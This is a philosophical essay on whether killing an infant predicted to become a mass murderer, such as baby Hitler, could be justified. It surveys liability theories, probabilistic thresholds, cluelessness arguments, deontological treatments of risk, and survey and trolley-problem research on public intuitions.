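McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, asks what people must have done to be liable to be killed, meaning that killing them would not wrong them even though they do not deserve to die. If someone deserves to die, others have a reason to kill them even when nobody is in danger, but liability gives no such reason. So even if the child were liable, killing them would be wrong if a foster family would certainly prevent the crimes.

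Thomson defended a very broad account of liability in "Self-Defense" (1991). She imagined that a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff while you are lying below with your leg in traction. The man will crush you, but you will cushion his fall and he will survive. In McMahan's version, you can save yourself only by impaling him on your sun umbrella. Most people think you may do so. Thomson argued that the man will violate your right not to be killed unless you kill him, so he has no right that you spare him. In her view, it makes no difference that he is not at fault or even doing anything.

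McMahan states Thomson's condition for liability as being about to violate a right, unless someone prevents it, where the right is important enough to justify killing in its defence. If any future violation counts, however distant, the infant is liable, because a million people will die unless it is killed. But then everyone who will ever murder anyone has lacked the right to life since birth, and a time traveller could permissibly kill any of them in the cot to save a single victim, which is very hard to believe. A defender of Thomson's account could reasonably insist on the difference between the man, who is already falling, and the infant, who has not started on anything.

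McMahan also doubts that the man violates anyone's right. A falling boulder cannot violate a right because it cannot choose what to do, and the man cannot choose either while he is falling. By this standard an infant cannot violate rights, though the adult it becomes will be able to.

### Responsibility for a threat

In 1994, McMahan and the philosopher Michael Otsuka independently argued that killing a person who is not responsible for the danger they pose is normally as wrong as killing an innocent bystander. In *Nonresponsible Killers* (2018), McMahan defends this conclusion with the case of a soldier facing a twelve-year-old boy. The boy's commanders have kidnapped him, lied to him about the enemy, and drugged him to suppress his inhibitions about killing. He will kill the soldier unless the soldier kills him first. McMahan believes the soldier normally may not kill the boy merely to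 save his own life.

McMahan compares the falling man with a person he calls Shield, who is standing between a murderer and the murderer's intended victim. The victim can shoot the murderer only after shooting Shield. McMahan thinks it would clearly be wrong to kill Shield. Someone who killed either Shield or the falling man would be removing an obstacle, not using a person as a tool. Neither chose to endanger anyone, so McMahan sees no good reason to treat them differently. He suspects that people approve of killing the falling man because they are used to thinking about attackers who are to blame.

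On the account McMahan proposed in 2005, people are liable only if they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm, through an action that has no objective justification. They need not be to blame. If a careful driver loses control through bad luck and is about to hit a pedestrian, the driver is liable, because the driver chose an activity that carries a small risk to others. But if a villain has secretly wired a man's phone to a bomb, the man is not liable for making a call that would set it off, because he could not have foreseen the danger.

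The infant has not chosen anything, so he is not liable. The mother isn't liable either. McMahan considers whether someone may kill an attacker's mother because she chose to have a child, knowing there was a tiny chance that he would become a murderer. He answers that having a child does not cause the child's later acts in a way that makes her responsible for them. So a time traveller who would rather not kill an infant has no better justification for killing Hitler's mother before his birth.

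### Frowe's duty to bear harm

Helen Frowe defended killing people like the falling man in *Defensive Killing* (2014). As McMahan explains her argument, people have a duty to bear quite serious harm to avoid killing someone with their own bodies, and others may enforce that duty when the person under it cannot carry it out. The duty does not require someone to die if they do not intend the threat they pose. Frowe therefore uses the duty to justify inflicting most of the harm of death, and justifies the rest as a lesser evil.

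Suppose that the falling man would lose 700 units by dying, and that he has a duty to bear 500 of them to avoid killing you. Only the other 200 then need a lesser-evil justification. Saving you from a loss of 700 far outweighs those 200, though it does not outweigh his whole loss.

McMahan replies that the falling man can do nothing to avoid landing on you, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so there is no duty to enforce. He also finds it hard to believe that a stranger would be morally required to kill the falling man to save you, which Frowe's view appears to imply because she thinks people are ordinarily required to act on lesser-evil justifications.

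These objections are even stronger when the person is an infant in a cot. Unlike the falling man's body, the infant's is not about to kill anyone. The duty not to murder will fall on the adult the infant becomes, who will be able to fulfil it. If Frowe's argument did extend to infants, it would matter most when there was only one future victim, because with a million victims, killing the child would be the lesser evil even if the child had no duty to bear any of the harm.

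### A culpable intention

In *Recipe for a Theory of Self-Defense*, Larry Alexander presents a view he developed with Kimberly Ferzan, that people who intend to do serious wrong are liable to preventive force as soon as they form the intention, though nobody may punish them until they act. In one of his examples, Dinah is having a picnic on a cliff when she notices a detonator that someone has left behind. She sees her enemy walking in the valley below and decides to use it to bring a boulder down on him. On this view, she is liable once she has decided, even though she has not yet moved.

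Alexander does not require an attack to be imminent. On his view, delay matters only because it gives people time to change their minds or something else time to stop them, which lowers the probability of harm. If the crimes are stipulated to be certain, the decades before them would therefore not protect the child from liability. The child is not liable because it lacks any intention to commit them. Alexander lists infancy, along with insanity, among the conditions that make even a present attacker innocent, so an infant who picked up a loaded gun would not be liable either.

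He also discusses people who do not yet intend any harm but soon will. At 11:45, a soldier is walking to his shift at a missile silo. At noon his dictator will order a nuclear attack on the United States, and the soldier, whom the regime has brainwashed, will launch the missile. An American team can stop him only by shooting him before he goes in. Like the child, he has no idea what he is going to do, and nobody will have a later chance to prevent it.

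Alexander thinks the team may shoot the soldier because his death is a lesser evil than the nuclear attack, not because he is liable. If the soldier were going to kill only one person, shooting him would be unjustified, though the intended victim might have an excuse for doing it. Alexander adds that people who will become culpable belong in the same category as the soldier, unless one thinks their future culpability already counts against them.

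This leaves open how many victims it would take to justify killing the child. Alexander suggests that if numbers count, a third party may kill one innocent attacker who threatens two people, so that fewer people suffer. The same reasoning would permit killing an infant who was going to murder two people. Many deontologists would find that number shockingly low, but Alexander can accept it because he applies the special protection against killing mainly to people who are used as a means, and the infant is not.

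### The boy who is certain to offend

McMahan (2018), in *Moral Liability to 'Crime-Preventing Neurointervention'*, comes closest to describing the child. His main subject is a man convicted of molesting children, whom a court could imprison or treat medically to remove the urge. McMahan argues that the man is liable to either because he has already molested a child and will probably do so again unless someone stops him. Since he is responsible for the danger, it is fairer for him to suffer harm than for his next victim to suffer it.

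McMahan then imagines an infallible test that identifies a small boy as a future offender, and holds that certainty about what the boy will do is not enough to make him liable. Some restraints might be justifiable when the boy is older, though McMahan takes no position on this. Any justification would have to be of another kind, such as a lesser-evil justification, which allows much less harm for the same benefit than liability does.

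Suppose prison would do the man 150 units of harm and spare one victim 100. Because he is liable, prison could still be proportionate, even though it harms him more than it helps the victim. The boy is not liable, so only the stricter lesser-evil standard could justify restraining him. If the harm prevented has to be ten times the harm done, sparing one victim 100 units justifies restraints that do the boy at most 10 units of harm, perhaps discreet supervision. The ratio is invented, but any plausible ratio would rule out treating the boy like the man.

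The difference is just as large when lives are at stake. Alexander suggests that a third party may kill three culpable attackers to save one victim. If the child were liable in the same way, killing the child to save one person would be easy to justify. The child is not liable, so the argument depends on the other 999,999 victims. McMahan allowed in 2005 that averting a disaster may sometimes justify killing an innocent person who threatens nobody. Mass murder could be such a disaster, but a single murder probably is not.

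Liability also affects who should pay for milder ways of preventing harm. In the man's case, McMahan argues that if the treatment is cheap and prison is expensive, it can be unfair to make taxpayers pay for prison just because the man prefers it, since he created the danger and they did not. The boy has not created any danger, so he has a much stronger claim that other people should pay for whatever harms him least. If guards or a foster family could prevent the boy's crimes, the public should pay for that, even if it is very expensive.

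A defender of rights also has a reason to wait, because the infant is not liable but the adult will be once he starts planning the murders. A time traveller who could choose the date should therefore kill the adult, even if killing the infant would save the same people. A strict negative utilitarian would kill the infant if both deaths were painless and caused equal grief, because the earlier death would also spare the murderer decades of suffering.

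## Acting on an uncertain prediction (from 2000)

Nobody can be certain what a child will do decades later, so anyone deciding whether to kill a real child would have to act on a probability. For a utilitarian who goes by expected results, even a very small probability can be enough to justify the killing. In 2000 the British philosopher James Lenman raised a deeper difficulty, arguing that people know almost nothing about the long-run effects of their actions.

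### The probability threshold

In the invented figures used earlier for classical utilitarianism, sparing a harmless child is worth 700 units and killing the child is worth −50, so killing is 750 units worse. Let *p* be the probability that the child will commit crimes that cause *H* units of harm. Sparing the child then has an expected value of 700 − *pH*, while killing the child is still worth −50. Killing has the higher expected value when *pH* is greater than 750. If *H* is 1,000,000, *p* must be greater than 750 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00075, or about one chance in 1,333.

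The threshold falls as the predicted harm grows. If each of a million murders did as much harm as killing the child, *H* would be 750,000,000 and the threshold would be one in a million. Anyone who counts such tiny chances of catastrophe, which almost any baby might seem to pose, must also count the chance that the child will grow up to prevent a catastrophe. If the two catastrophes are equally likely and equally large, they cancel out, leaving the 750 units of harm from killing the child. A prediction supports the killing only if it gives reason to think the crimes are more likely than some comparable good.

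On these figures, negative utilitarianism implies that killing is better even when *p* is zero, because sparing the child leaves 300 + *pH* units of expected suffering and killing leaves 50. There is a positive threshold only if the grief, fear and other side effects of the killing exceed the 300 units that the child would suffer if left alive. If they come to 500 units, killing is better when *pH* is greater than 200, so *p* must be above 0.0002, or one in 5,000.

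### One dangerous child in a million

Suppose that one child in a million will become a mass murderer. A test always identifies that child, but it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 999,999. It therefore flags about 1,001 children, and each has a chance of about 0.001 of being the dangerous one. That is above the threshold of 0.00075, so classical utilitarianism favours killing all of them. The killings cause a loss of 1,001 × 750 = 750,750 units and prevent a loss of 1,000,000, a net gain of 249,250.

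| Child | Chance of the crimes | Expected harm to others | Classical utilitarianism | Negative utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet tested | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | Spare | Kill |
| Cleared by the test | 0 | 0 | Spare | Kill |
| Flagged by the test | 1 in 1,001 | 999 | Kill | Kill |

The test makes no difference to the negative utilitarian, who still has the same reason to kill the 998,999 children it clears. If the side effects of each killing were 500 units of suffering, a negative utilitarian would spare those children but still kill the ones the test flags. The flagged children would be spared only if the side effects exceeded 1,299 units per child, which is the 300 in the child's own life plus the 999 expected from the crimes.

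For any one flagged child, sparing the child is about 99.9 per cent likely to turn out best. A utilitarian can still favour killing because a small chance of preventing an enormous harm outweighs a large chance of killing a harmless child. J. J. C. Smart said in *Utilitarianism For and Against* that we should choose in terms of "maximizing the probable benefit, not in terms of probably maximizing the ...". By that standard, killing one of the 1,000 harmless children would be subjectively right, though objectively wrong.

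A small change in the error rate can reverse the result. If the test wrongly flagged 0.14 per cent of harmless children instead of 0.1 per cent, it would flag about 1,401 children in all. The loss from killing them would be 1,050,750 units, more than the loss from the crimes, and classical utilitarianism would forbid it. Nobody could measure the test's accuracy this precisely without first checking it against many people known to have become mass murderers.

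A classical utilitarian should also repeat the test before killing anyone. If its errors are independent, a second round would clear all but about one of the 1,000 harmless children, leaving two suspects, each with an even chance of being the dangerous one. Killing both would do 1,500 units of harm, instead of 750,750 for killing all 1,001. Repeating the test would not help if it picked out a trait that all 1,001 children share. Rule utilitarians have separate reasons to ban the practice, such as the fear and abuse it would cause.

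### How well can anyone predict violence?

No real test is nearly as accurate as this hypothetical one. The psychiatrist Frederick Redlich studied Hitler's infancy and found a fairly normal child who showed few signs of what he would become.

Even ordinary homicide is hard to predict, because it is rare. The Pittsburgh Youth Study began following about 1,500 schoolboys in the late 1980s and deliberately included extra boys with early behaviour problems. Courts later convicted fewer than 40 of them of homicide. Suppose 40 of 1,500 boys would go on to kill, and a test identified all 40 but wrongly flagged a tenth of the others. It would flag 146 boys who never killed anyone, and nearly four in five of its warnings would be false.

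Classical utilitarianism would not favour killing the flagged boys. Each would have about a 21.5 per cent chance of becoming a killer. If one murder does 750 units of harm, the expected harm from sparing a boy is about 161 units, far less than the 750 units from killing him. The flagged children in the million were more than 200 times less likely to be dangerous, but the theory favoured killing them because their predicted crimes would do so much more harm.

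Psychologists and courts use risk instruments, which combine facts such as a person's age and criminal record into a rating. In 2012 Seena Fazel and colleagues published a review in the *BMJ* that combined 73 samples covering nearly 25,000 people. Almost a quarter of these people offended during an average follow-up of about four years. Typically, 41 per cent of those rated as moderate or high risk by the instruments for violence went on to be violent, so most of the warnings were false. These instruments were better at identifying safe people, as typically 91 per cent of those they rated as low risk did not become violent.

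On these figures, people with the higher ratings were between four and five times as likely to be violent as people with low ones. That difference may be useful to a parole board, but a test would have to multiply a one-in-a-million chance by 750 to reach the classical threshold. The instruments also rely heavily on past behaviour, and an infant has no relevant history.

### The rescuer and the ancestor

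Rescuing someone can have terrible results too, as in Smart's example of the man who saves Hitler from drowning in 1938. In the 1973 version, Smart adds that people should perhaps give the rescuer a medal as well as praise.

Something like this may really have happened. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, repeats a story from the priest Max Tremmel. Tremmel said that Johann Kühberger, his predecessor as music director at Passau cathedral, told him he had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning when they were both boys. Mogensen points out that the rescue depended on countless earlier choices, including whatever led Kühberger's parents to conceive him when they did.

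In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), Lenman imagined a bandit in Germany in 100 BCE who spares the life of a woman, one of Hitler's distant ancestors. If the bandit had killed her, Hitler would not have existed, so the Holocaust was a consequence of sparing her, though he could not have foreseen it. It is still unclear whether killing her would have been better, because another of her descendants may have prevented an even greater disaster, or someone worse than Hitler might have been born instead.

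Lenman thought almost everyone is in the bandit's position. Killing someone or having a child changes who will exist later, and those people's actions change who exists after them. Many trivial acts do the same by slightly altering when other people conceive a child. The effects anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny share of an act's total effects. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, a handout from an ethics course, uses this to argue against consequentialism. The argument is that if an act is right only when its actual consequences are best, nobody can tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, because its effects over thousands of years are unknown. But everybody can tell that he did, so consequentialism is false.

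Critics usually object that consequentialism clearly requires killing baby Hitler. Lenman's objection is almost the reverse, that consequentialism gives no usable answer about any real child. Someone who makes both objections has to explain how they can both be true.

### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), argues against Smart's assumption that the effects of an act fade with time, like ripples on a pond. Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and even a short delay can change which sperm fertilises the egg. If it does, a different child is born, and that child's whole life and descendants are effects of the help. These effects matter much more than whether the old lady got across.

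Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that an act's many good and bad effects are unlikely to balance out. In this model, each effect is equally likely to make the world better or worse by the same amount, like a step forwards or backwards. After many independent steps, the expected distance from the starting point is proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as many effects produce about ten times the expected imbalance. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident about which of two acts will turn out better.

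Expected value is different, because it depends on probabilities and not on what actually happens. Sparing a child might lead to a tyrant in the year 3000 whom killing the child would have prevented. With no evidence either way, the opposite is equally likely, so the two possibilities cancel out. Greaves argues that such effects do not change a judgement based on foreseeable ones. On this view, the calculation for the screened children includes the known chance of the crimes but not unknown tyrants in the distant future.

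Lenman objected that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, under which people give equal probability to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. The principle can contradict itself. If someone knows only that a book's cover is a single colour, dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives red a probability of one half, but listing ten possible colours gives it one tenth. Greaves thinks the principle is much less troublesome in cases like the old lady's, where swapping the two acts gives an equally plausible story. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Lenman's paper, argues that no such principle is needed, because saving a child's life has an expected value of one life saved and ignorance about the distant future gives no reason against saving the child.

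The expected-value reply also explains why the bandit did nothing wrong by a standard based on evidence. *The Cluelessness Objection* gives the similar example of a doctor who saves a pregnant woman whose descendant, centuries later, is Hitler. The doctor had no evidence that the woman's family was dangerous. Someone with a reliable prophecy about a particular child does have evidence, so Lenman's examples do not show that the two cases should get the same answer.

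### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves thinks there is a harder problem, which she calls complex cluelessness. It arises when people have reasons to expect good long-run effects and reasons to expect bad ones, but cannot tell which reasons are stronger. Mogensen's example is distributing bed nets against malaria, which might increase or reduce the future population, and either change might be good or bad. Treating good and bad effects as equally likely ignores the evidence, yet the evidence does not support any exact probability. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.

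Killing the infant Hitler looks like a complex case. Tens of millions of people who died in his war might have lived. But countries might then have developed nuclear weapons in peacetime, and the first time they used them, they might have fired large numbers at each other. It is hard to say how likely that is, and assuming it is exactly as likely as its opposite would be a guess.

Mogensen describes people in this position with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Under a rule called maximality, an act is permissible unless some alternative has greater expected value on every probability in the set. Suppose the evidence supports any probability between 0.0005 and 0.002 that a child will commit mass murder. Compared with sparing the child, killing has an expected loss of 250 units at the lower probability and an expected gain of 1,250 at the higher. Since neither act does better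 at every probability in the set, a classical utilitarian who follows maximality may choose either. A negative utilitarian who follows it must still kill the child unless side effects are large, because otherwise killing does better at every probability. Mogensen finds maximality plausible but doesn't claim it is the only correct rule.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops two theories that let people set aside the consequences about which they are clueless. This fits how most people think, but it could favour either sparing or killing the child. Setting aside the effects on world history would leave the infant's death and the parents' grief to consider. But anyone who thought the prophecy gave a good enough idea of the murders would have to count those too.

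Other consequentialists think ignorance of an act's consequences is a weak objection to their view. *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the results of a single act. Not killing children is surely one such pattern. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. Few people stop believing in a real world because a sceptic says they cannot know what it is like, and Dorsey thinks Lenman's argument should trouble consequentialists no more than that.

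The philosopher Joe Slater, writing in *The Journal of Ethics* in 2026, adds that Lenman's argument does not affect "closed scenarios", whose descriptions rule out unlimited further effects. The predicted-harm case becomes closed if we specify that the child will affect nobody's well-being except through the crimes and the family's grief. Consequentialists then know what their theory implies, so they cannot use cluelessness to avoid the verdict.

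### Would someone worse have taken his place?

The most familiar doubt about killing baby Hitler is that another dictator would have replaced him. In Stephen Fry's novel *Making History* (1996), a student uses time travel to make Hitler's father infertile. A more capable Nazi leader takes power instead, defeats the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons and conquers Europe.

If *r* is the probability that someone else will do equal harm once the child is dead, the killing prevents an expected harm of only *p*(1 − *r*)*H*. For the 1,001 flagged children, even a one-in-four chance of replacement changes the classical verdict, because 999 × 0.75 is just under the 750 units needed to justify each killing. But if the prophecy about one child is certain, an even chance of replacement still leaves an expected 500,000 units of harm prevented, and *r* would have to exceed 99.9 per cent for the killing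 to be wrong under classical utilitarianism.

The chance of a worse successor is a much stronger reason not to kill. If there were an even chance of a successor who did twice as much harm, the killing would prevent no harm on average, and if the successor did three times as much, the killing would increase harm on average.

The MIT handout suggests that Hitler's birth may not have been necessary for the Holocaust. Antisemitism, defeat in the First World War and the Depression would all have existed without him, and they could have brought another extremist to power. But people use Hitler as the example because he was exceptionally destructive. A successor drawn from the other politicians of the time could have been worse, but would probably have been less destructive, even if he was also a dictator.

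There may be no fact about who would have come to power. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that if a coin was never tossed, it is neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails. The consequences of an act that nobody performed depend on a vast number of such chances, including which children people would have conceived. He thinks determinism does not help, since "if you had gone to the pub" leaves open the exact moment of arrival, and a difference of a millisecond could change the rest of history. "If someone had killed the infant Hitler" leaves the exact moment open in the same way.

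This is a serious problem for consequentialists who say that the right act is the one that *would* have the best results. It is less serious for those who rely on probabilities instead, which is one of the remedies Hájek considers. They can ask how likely a worse dictator would be without assuming there is an unknown fact about who that dictator would have been.

### Deontologists and risk

Deontologists need an account of risk too, because almost everything people do carries some chance of killing an innocent person. Lazar says it would be absurd to treat a driver's tiny chance of killing someone on the way to the shops as being as strong a reason against acting as a certain death. The reason against killing must somehow weaken as the death becomes less likely. For example, someone who would save one person from certain death rather than cure any number of headaches may reasonably cure the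 headaches instead if the person's risk of death is small enough.

Lazar and Graham (2019), in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, complain that deontologists have mostly discussed what people may do when they know all the facts. One way to fill this gap is to borrow a method from decision theory. For each way the world might be, the agent judges how strongly moral reasons would support an act, multiplies that strength by the probability that the world is that way, and adds up the results. These reasons can include rights and duties, so using the method does not turn deontology into utilitarianism.

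It gives the flagged children more protection than one might expect. Killing one of them is certain to kill an innocent person, because even the future murderer is innocent now, and only the benefit is uncertain. The right not to be killed therefore keeps its full weight, while the reason to save a million people is only about a thousandth as strong as it would be if the benefit were certain. A driver, by contrast, gets a small but certain benefit and is very unlikely to kill anyone.

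An absolutist still forbids every killing. The answer is less clear for a threshold deontologist who would allow one killing to save at least 1,000 lives. Each killing has one chance in 1,001 of saving a million people, so it saves 999 on average, just below the threshold. But someone who kills all 1,001 children is certain to save a million people, far more than 1,000. So a fixed threshold seems to forbid the killings one at a time but permit them as a group. A threshold of 1,000 lives per killing avoids this inconsistency and forbids both, because the average is 999 lives per killing either way.

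Risk also makes it harder to explain why killing the child is so much worse than other ways of preventing the crimes. Suppose a treatment would remove the danger but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing any child who took it. Giving it to all 1,001 flagged children would kill about one of them on average, the same number as killing the dangerous child if anyone could identify that child. Many people would permit the treatment but not the killing. A deontologist can defend this by pointing out that each child runs only a small risk and that nobody intends a death, though this may not comfort the family of a child who died.

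Lazar and Graham also reject the assumption that people must always choose the act with the strongest support. Under that assumption, killing the child would change from forbidden to required as soon as the probability of the crimes passed a certain point. Lazar and Graham share the usual view that a lesser-evil justification often permits an act without requiring it, so someone just confident enough in a prediction to be permitted to kill a child could still refuse.

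## How the public and research participants answer (from 2015)

In October 2015 the New York Times Magazine asked some of its readers whether they would go back in time and kill Hitler as a baby. JTA's *NY Times Magazine asks readers* (2015) reported that 42 per cent said yes, 30 per cent said no and 28 per cent were unsure. Of those who gave a definite answer, 58 per cent said they would kill him. The magazine's editor, Jake Silverstein, told CNNMoney (2015) that he had expected more people to say yes.

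### What the poll measured

According to CNNMoney, the newspaper's research department put the question to 3,000 subscribers as part of a longer survey. If all of them answered, chance alone would shift the percentages by less than two points. A bigger problem is that subscribers to one American newspaper are not a cross-section of the public, and those who fill in its surveys may not be typical subscribers. In January the magazine had sent a standing panel of Times readers a survey whose results it planned to publish, according to Nieman Lab's *The New York Times is using its reader survey panel for journalism* (2015). The Hitler question may have gone to the same panel.

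The wording also makes the answers hard to interpret. The question was about what readers would do, not what would be right, and it left out most of the stipulations of the predicted-harm case. Someone who answered no might have thought that the killing was wrong, that it wouldn't prevent the war, that adoption would work as well, or that they could not kill a baby.

The public argument that followed was mostly about what the question left unspecified. Mother Jones' *Of Course You Should Go Back in Time and Kill Hitler* (2015) put aside the paradoxes of time travel and answered "hell yes", as did Jeb Bush, who was then running for president. The Federalist's *Why Killing Baby Hitler Is The Debate Of Our Era* (2015) called the question stupid because it assumes something impossible. Inverse's *A Philosopher Weighs in* found people on Twitter who could not imagine killing any baby and others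 who thought German nationalism would have done as much damage without Hitler. The argument returned in 2019, when the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro proposed moving the baby to a better home. jjmilt's *'The Twilight Zone' Saw the Dangerous Ethics of Killing Baby Hitler* quotes the journalist Dylan Matthews's reply that nobody has to be "a die-hard utilitarian" to accept one baby's death if it saves tens of millions of people. Matthews was right, since a threshold deontologist can accept it too.

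### Changing the numbers

Experiments can separate some of the reasons that the poll combined. *Beyond killing one to save five* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people's answers fit consequentialism, an absolute ban on killing, or a right that gives way when enough lives are at stake. The researchers recruited Americans and others through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and kept the answers of the 110 who passed an attention check. Each participant read one version of a story about Harry, who can save a group of people from a terrorist attack only by a plan that requires a bystander's death, and then rated whether he should go ahead, from −5 (very confident that he should not) to 5 (very confident that he should).

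| Harry's plan | Average rating | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Kill 99 people to save 100 | −2.2 | 27% |
| Kill 1 person to save 2 | 0.1 | 48% |
| Kill 1 person to save 100 | 2.2 | 80% |
| Take a 2% chance of killing 1 person to save 2 | 2.0 | 81% |

A consequentialist who accepts the story as told should favour all of these plans, because each saves more people than it kills. An absolutist should reject at least the first three. If the groups were alike apart from the version they read, at least 53 per cent of people would refuse to kill 99 to save 100 but agree to kill one to save 100, which fits neither theory. Ryazanov and colleagues therefore read the results as evidence of threshold deontology. They found support for killing in cases much smaller than the catastrophes philosophers usually have in mind when they discuss thresholds. No group had more than about 30 people, so the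 percentages are rough.

Participants' doubts about the story could explain part of the pattern. In seven earlier studies with 968 participants, reported in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues found that people's own sense of what would happen overrode the outcomes they had been told to assume. A consequentialist who thought Harry's plan had less than a 99 per cent chance of working should refuse to kill 99 people to save 100, but should refuse to kill one to save two only if the chance was below a half. About half the participants would not kill one to save two, so doubt would have to be very strong to account for so many refusals.

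Another possible explanation is that people are consequentialists who count a killing as worse than a natural death. In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues answer that the terrorists' victims would also be killed. A utilitarian of rights, who wants as few killings as possible, would therefore favour killing one person to save two just as surely as to save 100.

The next experiments tested whether people care about the ratio of lives saved to lives lost or the difference between them. On average, 135 participants rated killing one person to save two, 10 to save 20 and 100 to save 200 all close to zero, although the first plan saves only one more person than it kills and the last saves 100 more. The study was too small to rule out a slight effect of the difference, but the result favours ratio thresholds over fixed ones.

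Another 129 people read about Bob, who can stop a missile from hitting a house only by setting off an explosion that will kill people in a field. The ratio was again two to one, but this time between 77 and 80 per cent favoured acting. Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that people judge detailed stories differently from abstract ones. Another possible explanation is the doctrine of double effect, because Harry's plan requires the bystander's death, while Bob would still save the house if the people in the field survived. Killing the child is closer to Harry's plan in this respect, so the lower figures are probably the better guide.

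### Changing the odds

Ryazanov and colleagues also varied the probabilities in the scenario of Bob's missile. In one experiment, with 616 participants, the people in the house were certain to die unless Bob acted, but the probability of harm to the people in the field varied. When acting would save five people, 86 per cent favoured it if it was certain to kill one person, and 92 per cent if it had a 1 per cent chance of killing 100, although both mean one expected death. Across the whole experiment, the probability of harm made no significant difference.

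In a second experiment, with 603 participants, the deaths in the field were certain but the danger to the house was uncertain, which is much closer to acting on a prediction about a child. Of those asked whether Bob should kill one person to save five who would certainly die, 93 per cent said yes. Only 44 per cent said yes when the missile had a 1 per cent chance of killing 500 people, although the expected number saved is five in both versions.

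A utilitarian who goes by expected results has to treat the two versions alike, but the participants did not. Their caution is directly relevant to the hypothetical test that flags 1,001 children to find one future mass murderer. Each flagged child has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being dangerous, a tenth of the lowest probability in the experiment. But the expected number of lives saved per killing is far higher, at 999 instead of five, so the results do not show how people would answer in that case. They do suggest that many people would want much stronger evidence than the classical utilitarian threshold requires.

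People also seem to care how close an act brings somebody to certain death. In *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021) asked participants whether someone should save two people by raising four bystanders' risk of death by 25 percentage points. Participants gave an average rating of 1.55 to raising the risk from 0 to 25 per cent and −0.55 to raising it from 75 to 100 per cent, even though each adds one expected death. Neither consequentialism nor any familiar version of deontology predicts this pattern. The pattern would count against killing the child, whose risk of death rises to 100 per cent.

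Nelkin and colleagues describe a related result. Participants who saw a single plan rated killing one bystander for certain nearly the same as a 25 per cent chance of killing four, but those who had to choose between the two plans preferred to spread the risk across four people. The same preference would favour giving all 1,001 flagged children a treatment that kills one in a thousand over killing the one dangerous child, though each would kill about one child.

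The experiments cannot show that participants had a principle in mind. Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge that threshold deontology might describe people's answers without causing them. In a discussion of such dilemmas, *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* suggests studying the psychological mechanisms behind the answers instead of treating them as support for abstract principles. Someone whose willingness to kill rises with the number saved may just feel two conflicting pressures, one of which gets stronger as that number grows.

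### Trolleys in 42 countries

The participants in these experiments came from one website, but larger studies have found some similar reactions around the world. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected answers from 70,000 people to three versions of the trolley problem in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020). On average across countries, 81 per cent would turn the trolley from five people onto one, 72 per cent would do so in Thomson's looped-track case, and 51 per cent would push a large man off the footbridge. The three cases ranked in the same order in every country.

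The percentages are less reliable than the order. Participants volunteered through a popular website, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third were young, college-educated men. Support also varied widely between countries, and Americans were much more willing than people in China or Japan to sacrifice the one person.

Support for sacrifice was higher in countries where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones. Awad and colleagues suggest this is because people tend to distrust someone who would sacrifice one person for five, and losing their trust does more harm where friends are hard to replace. This recalls Smart's remark that people would rightly fear a man tough enough to frame the scapegoat. The explanation also implies that some participants may say whatever makes them look trustworthy.

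*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in 45 countries that repeated earlier ones by the psychologist Joshua Greene. In every group of countries, people were less willing to accept a killing that required physical force against the victim. People's answers to the baby Hitler case could therefore depend on how they imagine the killing. A time traveller who smothers the infant will probably seem worse than one who presses a button, even if the infant dies just as painlessly either way.

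Professional philosophers are more reluctant to push the man than the website's visitors were. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 63 per cent of the philosophers who answered would turn the trolley and 13 per cent would not. On the footbridge, 22 per cent would push the man and 56 per cent would not, so 28 per cent of those who took a side would push. The rest gave other answers or none. Roughly a third favoured each of consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express.

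### Victims who threaten nobody

The child in the predicted-harm case is going to hurt others, but Harry's bystander, the people in Bob's field and the man on the footbridge are not. The experiments therefore measure how people weigh the number of people saved against an innocent person's life, but not whether they would weigh these differently if that person would later be guilty of hurting others.

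People could be more or less willing to kill a baby who will become a murderer than to sacrifice a stranger in a trolley problem. They may feel that a future murderer has less of a claim to live, as some defenders of killing baby Hitler seem to. They may also find it easier to remove a danger than to use someone's body to stop a trolley. But many people who would sacrifice an adult stranger might refuse to sacrifice a baby.

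An experiment could separate these possibilities by keeping the number of victims the same and varying only the child's role. The child could be someone who will grow up to murder 100 people, someone who will unknowingly infect 100 people with a fatal disease, or someone harmless whose organs could save 100 people. If people were more willing to kill the future murderer than the future carrier, they would be counting future guilt against the child. If they treated those two alike but spared the harmless child, the difference that mattered to them would be whether the child is the source of the danger. The New York Times poll can't distinguish these reactions because it covered only the case of Hitler as a baby.

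### Are these reactions evidence about morality?

Nelkin and colleagues treat judgements about cases only as evidence to weigh against general principles, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Nobody in this research claims that a majority can make a killing right.

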